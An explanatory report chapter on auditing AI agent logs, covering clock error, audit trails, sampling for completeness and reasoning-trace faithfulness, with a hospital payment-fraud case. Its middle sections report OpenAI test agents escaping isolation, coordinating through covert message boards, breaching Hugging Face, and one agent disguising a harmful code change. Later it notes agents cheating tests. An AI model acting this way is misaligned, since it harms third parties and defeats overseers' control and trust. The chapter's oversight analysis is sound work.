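If the platform didn't store the run number, the investigator would have to match records by time, amount and account. A payment of $48,200 to a new account at about 09:16 would probably have only one match. Small, common payments are harder to match. If a platform handles one payment a second and 1% of them are for exactly $500, a search within five seconds either side of a $500 payment call covers about ten payments and would turn up an unrelated $500 payment about one time in ten. A search within five minutes either side covers about 600 payments and would turn up about six unrelated $500 payments. But the narrower search would miss the right payment if the two systems' clocks differed by eight seconds.

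The fields may also differ between systems. The platform might deduct a $25 fee and record $48,175, show only the last four digits of the account, or log the date the money reached the other bank. Also, if the harness gets no reply and retries the call, its log contains two calls, whether one payment went through or two.

Because the fraudulent payment went to a different account, an investigator who searches the platform for payments to the supplier's genuine account will find nothing for this invoice and might conclude that the hospital never paid it. The investigator has to search instead by the amount or by the account number in the payment call.

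Investigators sometimes have to link records from different organizations that share no identifier designed for that purpose. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two incidents through a set of stolen credentials that both had found. As in a rebuilt lineage graph, the timeline should mark which matches the investigator inferred.

### When clocks disagree

Every computer clock is slightly wrong. If one clock may be off by up to E₁ and another by up to E₂, in either direction, then:

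true gap = apparent gap ± (E₁ + E₂)

The logged times of two events show which happened first only if they differ by more than the two clocks' maximum errors added together. If each clock can be off by up to 50 milliseconds, that limit is 100 milliseconds. Two calls logged 50 milliseconds apart could really have been 150 milliseconds apart, or could have happened in the opposite order. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-47* makes the same point about brokers. If one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds slow and another's is 50 milliseconds fast, their records of simultaneous events will be 100 milliseconds apart.

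This explains the conflict in the hospital's table. The platform's acceptance appears 45 milliseconds before the call, but given the possible clock error, it could have come anywhere from 145 milliseconds before the call to 55 milliseconds after it. The parent IDs show that the call came first, because the platform's step followed from the harness's.

The investigator can also use the pair of entries to compare the clocks. Say the harness logged the platform's reply at 09:16:02.320. By the harness's clock, the platform must have accepted the payment between .140 and .320, but the platform logged it at .095, so the platform's clock was 45 to 225 milliseconds behind the harness's. Each clock is off by at most 50 milliseconds, so they can't differ by more than 100, which narrows the range to 45 to 100 milliseconds. The investigator can apply this correction to other events that the platform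 logged around the same time.

Systems can also order related events without clocks. Leslie Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) describes how each system can keep a counter, raise it by one at each event and send the number with every message. The receiver raises its own counter past the number it receives. If the harness sends the payment call as event 14 and the platform's counter stands at 9, the platform numbers the acceptance 15. The method guarantees only that an effect has a higher number than its cause, so an unrelated event numbered 20 may have happened before both the call and the acceptance.

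Counters and trace IDs can't show which of two events came first if no message connects them. This matters when a rule depends on their order. Suppose an agent requests approval and sends a payment at the same moment, and the logs record the approval and the payment within 50 milliseconds of each other. An investigator can't tell whether the approval came first. If the harness must wait for the approval and include its ID in the payment call, the payment record shows that the approval came first.

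### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

US financial regulators had to solve these problems on a much larger scale after the "flash crash". At about 2:40 p.m., the price of the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, fell 5% in five minutes. As it recovered, hundreds of individual shares and funds plunged, some to a penny or less, before they rebounded too.

After the flash crash of May 6, 2010, regulators wanted to know whether buyers had disappeared first from the futures market or from the stock market. The E-Mini futures contract trades on a single market, so the CFTC, which regulates futures, had its data within weeks. Stocks traded on many exchanges, each with its own formats and conventions. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC official, describes how a dedicated team spent three months on the problem and didn't have all the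 data in one database until mid-August.

The SEC staff first tried to combine several existing audit trails. They could link the trading in a given stock, but they couldn't reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in sequence, according to the SEC's account in the Federal Register (2012). They eventually combined more than 5.3 billion records of order data from four exchanges. The final report came out on September 30, almost five months after the crash, and the reconstruction still covered only an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders.

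The people who supplied the data warned that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond. Berman's team mostly worked minute by minute, which was precise enough for its main question but not for determining the order of individual trades within a minute. Waiting buy orders in the E-Mini fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 some four minutes later, before the stock market collapsed.

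The joined data also corrected the first suspicions of Berman and his colleagues, who had been tempted to link the crash to trading pauses on the New York Stock Exchange and routing problems at another exchange because they happened at the same time. In interviews, many traders said instead that they had pulled back because prices were moving so fast that they doubted their own data. The regulators needed these interviews because the order records could show when traders withdrew, but not why.

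### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single record of orders across the US stock and options markets. The SEC later cited the slow reconstruction of the crash as a reason to build the system. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported full implementation in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

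The trail links records through what its plan calls a "daisy chain". Suppose a broker receives an order under one number and sends it to an exchange under another. The broker reports both numbers and the exchange reports the second, so the central database can join the two reports. The database then gives every event in the chain one shared ID. Each pair of neighbors in the chain only has to record the same number, whereas a trace ID has to be passed from start to finish. A hospital and a supplier whose agents run on different software could do the same.

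The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) repeats an earlier warning that regulators may be unable to join sources that have no key fields in common, or whose fields aren't detailed enough. Joining records also takes time. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after a trade, receive notice of errors by noon and send corrections by 8 a.m. on the third day. Regulators get corrected, linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth day, so they can use the consolidated audit trail for investigations but not to stop a crash in progress.

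#### Clock rules

FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* requires brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of the official US time, or within one second for clocks they use only for orders handled manually or for allocating trades to accounts. Exchanges must keep theirs within 100 microseconds (0.1 milliseconds), according to *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?* from the CAT NMS Plan, which runs the audit trail.

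| Clocks compared | Gap needed to establish the order |
|---|---|
| Two exchanges | More than 0.2 ms |
| A broker and an exchange | More than 50.1 ms |
| Two brokers | More than 100 ms |
| Two brokers' clocks for manual orders | More than 2 seconds |

Under FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-23*, the 50 milliseconds have to cover the combined error from the difference between official time and the time provider's clock, the delay in sending the time to the firm, and the drift of the firm's own clock. A deployer that counts only its own clock's drift will overestimate the precision of its timeline.

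While the SEC was considering the plan, Commissioner Kara Stein objected that the limit was too loose. She said that with clocks off by up to 50 milliseconds, regulators could sequence only 8% of unrelated stock trades, Markets Media reported. Events for a single order are easier to sequence because the identifiers connect them.

Brokers must also log each clock synchronization and its result, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *What clock synchronization procedures are required*. With these logs, an investigator can use a firm's measured clock error instead of the permitted error. If two brokers' logs show that their clocks were within 5 milliseconds of official time that day, the investigator can order events whose timestamps are more than 10 milliseconds apart.

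#### Cost and privacy

In 2016 the SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after cuts, is about $156 million. Building it had already cost over $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. One reason for the higher costs is volume, since the plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year and the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024.

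The firms that supply the data also fought over who should pay. In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan in a case brought by Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and an industry group. It did so mainly because the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers, according to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. The SEC has since replaced the plan with a temporary one. It has also saved money by letting the exchanges delete data after three years, which limits how far back an investigator can look.

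The original plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail would have collected customers' Social Security numbers, birth dates, names and addresses. The SEC dropped these requirements in stages from 2020, and in January 2026 it permanently removed personal details from the plan. The head of the American Securities Association called the trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

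The trail now identifies customers by code. The broker converts a customer's Social Security number into an interim code, and an isolated system converts that into a customer ID. Regulators can follow one person's trades across several brokers without knowing the person's name, and can ask a broker for the name if they need it. A foreign customer who gives different brokers different government IDs may receive several codes, and the SEC acknowledges that this could hide part of the customer's trading. A hospital that replaces names with codes in its logs would have the same problem with anyone who appears under more than one number.

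On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the trail and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report largely the same data. The proposal would keep the clock limits of 50 milliseconds and one second for most firms and require them to store synchronization logs for at least three years, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments are due by January 25, 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

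### Airstrikes missing from the log

The stock market investigators knew that their data was incomplete, but military reviewers for the US-led coalition that began bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria in 2014 often treated their strike log as complete. When relatives, journalists or monitoring groups reported civilian deaths, reviewers checked whether the coalition had recorded a strike near that place and time. If they found none, they could dismiss the report as not credible.

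For *The Uncounted*, published in The New York Times Magazine in November 2017, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked the coalition's records against evidence on the ground. They visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and witnesses, and gave the coalition the coordinates of 103 strikes in three areas. They found that the coalition's most common reason for denying a report was that it had no record of a strike at that time or place.

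Air Force analysts compared the coordinates with their data. They classed 30 of the 103 as probable coalition strikes, and 65 were within 600 meters of a strike in the records.

| Matching rule | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable coalition strike | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
| Within 600 meters of a recorded strike | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |

Under either rule, about one strike in five killed civilians, while the coalition's own figures implied one in 157. But the looser rule more than doubles the number of deaths linked to the coalition. A strict rule can leave out real strikes with imprecise coordinates, and a loose one can match a site to the wrong strike. The remaining 38 sites could be unmatched because records are missing, locations are wrong, or another force, such as Iraq's, bombed them. The sample came from three areas, so it can't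 establish the rate for the whole war.

Separate evidence indicated that strike counts could be incomplete. In February 2017, Military Times reported that the Air Force's public data left out strikes by Army helicopters and some other aircraft, including at least 456 strikes in Afghanistan in 2016. This public database and the reviewers' internal log had the same basic weakness, which was that one organization's list didn't include everyone carrying out strikes.

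US Central Command replied to the Times in 2017 that the coalition was conducting one of the most precise air campaigns in military history. Precision describes where bombs land, so the reply didn't address whether the log contained every strike. In December 2021, the Times published an analysis of more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of civilian deaths. A Central Command spokesman said mistakes happen even with the best technology, and that the military tried to learn from them.

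In January 2022, the research organization RAND published a study that Congress had required, *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*. It found considerable weaknesses in how the department assessed and investigated reports of harm, and recommended that reviewers use a wider range of information. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan the same day. The plan, released that August, called for standard reporting and a shared system for data on civilian harm. Congress wrote a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law in December 2022, and the department issued a binding policy a year later.

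In March 2025, news organizations reported that the Pentagon, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, was moving to close both the center and the office responsible for the policy. A written policy alone would not prevent the old error from returning, because better matching depends on people who maintain the data and answer outside reports.

### When a missing entry is evidence

A missing log entry can be evidence that an event didn't happen, but it isn't proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the log was to contain the event if it had happened, and how likely the search was to find it.

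The hospital faces this question because its approval queue has no entry for the change of bank details. Suppose the investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that someone approved the change. If the queue records 99% of approvals and the search finds every entry, the lack of an entry lowers that chance to about 1%. If the queue records only 60% of approvals, the chance is still about 29%.

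A poor search can do as much damage as a poor log. If the queue records 99% of approvals but the search misses one entry in five, perhaps because some are filed under an old supplier number, the chance is about 17%. The hospital could estimate what the queue misses by comparing it with a second, independent log, and test the search by looking for approvals it knows took place.

The investigator should also record the search itself, including the system, the identifiers and the period searched. An entry such as "The approval queue has no entry for this supplier, under its current or former number, between 08:52 and 09:17" lets others check the conclusion and repeat the search if another supplier number or a second queue comes to light, which they couldn't do from "Nobody approved the change" alone.

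## Review: reading the records and testing whether they are complete

The hospital's logs contained the fraudulent payment for 75 days before anyone looked at them. Stored records provide oversight only if someone reads them, and that person must know enough about the hospital's payments to recognize a bad one and be able to get it stopped. Memorial Healthcare System also had activity records that it didn't review regularly.

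### Five steps from a log to a decision

A daily review of the invoice agent's work could go as follows:

1. Select. The reviewer picks out the runs that could do the most damage. At the hospital, these are the runs that changed a supplier's bank details, about two a day.
2. Sample. The reviewer adds 20 runs drawn at random from the rest, to find problems that nobody thought to look for.
3. Read. The reviewer follows each trace from the first input to the last tool call and compares it with the policy in force that day.
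4. Verify. The reviewer checks important entries against another system. If the trace says that a clerk telephoned the supplier, the telephone system should have a record of the call.
5. Escalate. If something is wrong, the reviewer tells a named person who can freeze payments, and that person records the decision.

Reading all 2,000 of the day's runs would take 333 hours at ten minutes a trace. Reading the 22 runs in this review would take three hours and 40 minutes. They would include the fraudulent change of bank details, which a random sample of 22 would include only about 1% of the time. A review the next morning would reveal the fraud on day 1, when the bank might still be able to recall the money. To prevent the payment, someone would have to review the change before the agent could use the new account number.

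The random part of the review is better at finding common faults. If the agent misreads the due date in 2% of its runs, one day's sample of 20 has a 33% chance of including such a run, and five days' samples together have an 87% chance.

Who should review the records depends on the type of fault. An experienced accounts-payable clerk would notice that the supplier's email came from an unfamiliar address, but might not realize that a tool had returned an error and the agent had carried on. An engineer might notice only the error. The hospital may need both reviewers, and neither should be the manager responsible for the agent's results.

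### Warnings that OpenAI didn't connect

The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a company can notice signs of trouble several times and still respond too late. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of agents it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents improvised a message board on an internal server for software packages, reached the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

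OpenAI describes earlier signs in its own technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and some internet access that OpenAI hadn't allowed. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the package server as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

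The server failed on July 4. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although responders had identified the board eight days earlier.

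OpenAI had therefore captured the evidence, and some of its staff had read it, but the process failed at the fifth step, escalation. The test asked agents to attack software, so a responder who saw only the June alert could have mistaken the activity for part of the test. Someone who had also seen the May observation would have had more reason to worry. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and says it is still reviewing how it handled them.

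OpenAI had also weakened the records by giving many of its research workloads the same credential for the package server. The company removed the credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6. To find out who had written July's messages, the outside investigators had to search the agents' transcripts for the action that produced each one.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On July 19, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems prompted a new investigation. The following day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. OpenAI told Hugging Face, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

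Several attackers can use the same leaked credential, so that match alone didn't prove the two companies were investigating one incident. But Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its evidence. Three matches between records that the companies had kept separately made a coincidence very unlikely.

OpenAI has since changed its rules for escalation. Software now monitors agents' reasoning and actions during more of the company's research, and OpenAI aims to have staff notified within 30 minutes of a concern being detected. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. On June 27, the test had continued while its significance was unclear.

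OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because the company already knew what this one looked like when it assessed the monitoring.

The hospital could adopt the same default by holding all payments to a supplier if a reviewer can't confirm the supplier's new bank details within 30 minutes. A mistaken hold might delay an invoice by a day, but releasing a payment by mistake could cost $48,200.

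### What the outside investigators had to work with

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used two main sets of records.

The first was a copy of the message board. Its roughly 1.2 million entries came to just over 70,000 distinct messages and files, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long.

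#### Rebuilding the missing times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators instead looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between by counting steps. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160, they would put step 120 at 10:10. The estimate would be wrong if one of those steps had taken 20 minutes.

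Wijk and colleagues tested the method by hiding a known time and predicting it from its neighbors. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. These were relatively easy cases, because the known times tended to be close together.

As a separate check, OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were right to within a few seconds for the ten actions where the agent had seen a clock, and to within a few minutes for the ten in between those sightings. That is accurate enough to show in which hour hundreds of agents joined the attack, but not which of two agents acted first if they acted within a minute of each other. OpenAI would not have needed to work out the times this way if it had saved a timestamp with every action.

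#### A first selection that was too narrow

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more. OpenAI had chosen these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to a transcript.

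OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the 15 messages. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for some missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It selected them with a simple text search for the board's location. A search for signs of a known problem tends to confirm what the searcher already believes, and the wider set did change the investigators' conclusions. Greenblatt wrote afterward that their understanding of what had happened and what the agents were trying to achieve had "shifted greatly" (Jackson and Ford, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, 2026).

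The investigators then repeated their test on the wider set with a new sample of 100 messages. They traced 93 messages to the exact actions that wrote them and six more to an agent but not a specific action. They couldn't trace the last one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. Some transcripts ended early or were missing part of the run.

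About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that did not match what had run, which an earlier AI search had missed. So even a transcript with no gaps, in tamper-evident storage, needs checking against another source.

### How many records to check

An auditor can use the same kind of test to put a limit on how much is missing. Suppose a fraction p of all actions has no record. The chance that a randomly chosen action has a record is 1 − p, so the chance that all n actions in a random sample have one is:

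(1 − p)ⁿ

If 3% of records are missing, the chance of finding a record for every one of 100 randomly chosen actions is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%. So if the auditor finds all 100 records, either less than about 3% are missing or the sample was one that would come up less than one time in 20. Statisticians say that the missing share is below about 3% with 95% confidence. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, so the auditor needs about 300 actions to lower it to 1%.

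| Actions sampled, all found in the records | Missing share is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The required sample size hardly depends on the total number of actions, as long as that total is much larger than the sample. A hospital with 10,000 payments and a bank with 10 million need samples of about the same size for the same limit.

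The limit is higher when some actions are missing. Wijk and colleagues found the exact action for 93 of 100 messages, which alone is consistent with a capture rate from about 86% to 97%. Their estimate of "a bit over 90%" is near the middle of that range, and a separate estimate based on interruptions to the runs supports it. They identified the agent for 99 of the 100 messages, which supports a share of at least about 95%, but a sample of that size is not quite enough to establish "well over 95%".

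#### Drawing the sample from somewhere else

As with the Defense Department's list of transactions, an auditor can't test whether a log is complete by sampling entries from that log. The OpenAI investigators instead took messages from the board and searched for them in the transcripts.

The result applies only to what the second source contains. An agent that read the board but never posted could not appear in a sample of messages. Some agents also exchanged files elsewhere, although the investigators believe these channels carried only a small minority of the communication.

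A serious loss is possible even when only a small percentage of entries is missing. If the hospital made 9,900 payments in a period, picked 300 at random from its bank statement and found them all in its log, as many as 99 payments could still be missing from the log. The test works well for deciding whether a log is reliable enough in general. For payments, where one missing entry may be the fraudulent one, the hospital should have software match every line of the bank statement to the log.

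Rare kinds of action also need their own sample. If changes of bank details make up 1% of the agents' actions, a random sample of 300 will contain about three. Even if the log were missing half of these changes, all three would still appear in it about one time in eight. An auditor who wants a 3% limit on missing bank-detail changes has to sample 100 of those changes.

### AI as the reader

People could not have read the OpenAI transcripts in the time available. A transcript of one million tokens has about 750,000 words, which would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, and many of these transcripts were longer.

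The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. They used about $400,000 worth of access, or about $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. The hospital's traces would be far shorter, so each would cost much less to read.

Using AI to read the transcripts shifted the bottleneck to reading the AI's analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The investigators ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behavior, but didn't have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of them. A hospital that pays for an AI reviewer would be no better off if its staff never read the reports.

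#### The mistakes the AI readers made

Wijk and colleagues describe several errors. An AI reader missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

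Results also depended on how the investigators worded the question. About 20% of agents showed one kind of behavior under a strict definition, and around 50% did under looser ones. An auditor who reports such a figure should publish the definition with it.

The AI readers also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent gave a harmful code change an innocent-looking description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader, asked to check the first, suggested that the summary might have made the behavior sound worse than it was.

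The investigators also had to consider whether GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reading the transcripts, was honest. It had taken part in the incident and made up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports their warning that relying on the model could weaken the investigation. Without it, however, they would have left nearly all the transcripts unread in the six days they had.

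#### Testing an AI reader

The hospital can measure how often an AI reader misses a problem by planting traces with known faults among the real ones. If the reader finds 45 of 50 planted faults, it catches about 90% of faults of that kind. The same test works for human reviewers. The test gives little information about faults nobody thought to plant, so a person should also read a random sample of the traces the AI passed.

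False alarms matter as much as misses when faults are rare. Suppose two of the hospital's 2,000 daily runs have a serious fault, and the AI reader catches 90% of faulty runs and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. It would flag an average of about 22 runs a day, about 20 of them sound, and a clerk could check them all. If it wrongly flagged 5% of sound runs, the clerk would have about 102 to check and would probably start dismissing them unread.

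The hospital should also require the reader to cite the log entry behind each finding, so the clerk can open that entry instead of trusting a summary.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Much of the research on using AI to read logs covers the narrower task of finding the step that caused a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. In each log, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

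In the hospital's case, the decisive step was the change to the supplier's bank details at 09:14. Opening the fraudulent email wasn't a mistake, because reading email is part of the agent's job. The loss occurred when the payment was made two minutes later, but by then the supplier file was already wrong. A reader that blamed the payment would send engineers to repair the wrong part of the process.

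The best results on Who&When were 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the decisive step. TRAIL, which the AI testing company Patronus AI released the same year, has 148 traces in which people marked 841 errors. Models had to give both the location and the type of each error, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 11%.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both tests, so these scores are a poor guide to what an auditor could get now. Later work has also changed the method. AgentRx, which Microsoft researchers released in early 2026 with a set of 115 failed runs, turns the rules for a task into explicit checks and applies them to each step. It then gives a list of the violations, with their evidence, to a model that picks the decisive step. AgentRx's developers report that it finds this step more often than earlier methods did.

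The hospital could write such a check for its own policy, requiring the trace to contain a record of a telephone call to the supplier before any change of bank details. The check would flag the 09:14 step without any judgment by a model. But it would pass a run in which the clerk had called the thief's number, unless a second check compared the number called with the one in the old supplier record.

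In the more recent OpenAI investigation, AI readers found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages in transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. This is easier than finding a decisive step, because the reader already has the text it is looking for. The same readers often misjudged what an agent's behavior meant. On this evidence, an auditor can leave much of the searching to an AI reader, but a person should check its judgments before anyone acts on them.

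### Who decides what the investigators see

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behavior between June 26 and July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate.

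It therefore also excluded the escalation failure. The public account of who saw which warning in May and June comes from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to help validate its key findings. OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt the company gave the agents, as Forlini points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The outside report describes the instructions in general terms.

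*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several critics of these terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that they made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared the task to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups such as METR depend on the companies they examine for continued access, which gives them a reason to be gentle.

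OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the researchers' work as an independent investigation. The researchers received free use of the model but no other payment. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private version. The researchers state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report.

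Wijk and colleagues acknowledge the pressure that Krueger describes. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions and call the arrangement "an excellent precedent".

Wildeford's comparison overstates the loss of evidence. OpenAI preserved the transcripts and the message board. After the researchers' first tests showed large gaps, it also widened their access, which raised the coverage from about 30% to more than 90%. A company that wanted to hide the agents' behavior would be unlikely to do that. But the researchers couldn't run the main model again, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident, and OpenAI could also have refused to widen their access.

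The review's scope also kept the METR and Redwood researchers from examining whether the July behavior was part of a wider pattern. Even perfect records of that week would not have revealed that another group of OpenAI's agents had used a German programming wiki as a message board. Those agents had been active there for about two months, according to outside researchers whom Nolan cites. OpenAI confirmed the episode in September 2026, only after Reuters reported it. The company said that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents and that it was developing a framework for reporting them.

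Members of Congress had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security incidents. Both companies replied, but neither was transparent enough, according to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers. Cotra has argued that outsiders shouldn't have to rely on companies to invite them in or share data voluntarily. State officials can also use subpoenas to obtain records. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent one to OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

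The hospital can't issue subpoenas, but it can negotiate access to the records before anything goes wrong. Its contract with the vendor that runs the harness could let the hospital's auditor choose the period, draw the sample and see every trace in that sample. Those terms would be harder to negotiate on day 75, when the vendor might be liable for the loss.

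## Reasons: whether records can show why an agent acted

An auditor who could read every trace from the day of the payment would know what the agent did but might not know why it trusted the fraudulent email. The hospital could look for the reason in the instructions and data the agent received, the reasoning trace it wrote before acting, an explanation it gives afterward, and reruns of the case with one input changed.

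### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table runs from the strongest evidence of what caused the change of bank details to the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can prove in the invoice case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns with one input changed | How much more often the agent changes the bank details when the email is present | They give a rate, which may not settle what happened in one run |
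| Instructions and data | What could have influenced the agent, and what could not | They don't show which item did |
| Reasoning trace | What the model wrote about the email before the change | It may omit or misstate an influence |
| Later explanation | How the model answers when someone asks | The model writes it after the event, and the question can shape it |

The instructions and data given to an agent are better evidence of why it acted than its reasoning trace, because they can rule causes out. If the supplier's notice about bank details never entered the model's input, the agent can't have ignored it, even if that explanation appears in the trace. But reading the trace can suggest a cause that nobody would have thought to test.

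Suppose the trace contains the line "Supplier has confirmed by phone, so the policy is met". The hospital would search the input and find that only the fraudulent email mentions a phone call. It could then rerun the case with that mention deleted. If the agent now usually refuses the change, the hospital has good evidence that the agent mistook the thief's claim for the hospital's own check.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

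Developers train reasoning models to write out extended reasoning before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may contain information the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave, because training typically rewards the final answer and doesn't judge the reasoning directly. The reasoning becomes less revealing if a developer also trains the model on how its reasoning looks.

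Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning showed a plan to cheat a test by skipping checks on its code. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in also relied on reasoning in the agents' transcripts.

A trace is faithful if the steps it gives match the process that produced the answer. Nobody can yet read that process directly, so researchers look for signs of a mismatch. One method, which *Lie to Me* (2026) describes in a review of earlier work, is to cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it. If inserting a serious mistake doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

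Another method is to plant a hint and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored option A. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

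At such rates, a trace that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that there was none. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the email's claim about a telephone call swayed the agent. If the model mentions such influences only 25% of the time, a trace that doesn't mention the claim lowers that chance to about 43%.

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for mismatches without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

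Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and rates can differ between models and tasks, so the hospital shouldn't apply the 25% figure to its own agent. It could instead plant harmless hints in test invoices and count how often the agent's reasoning mentions them.

#### Newer models

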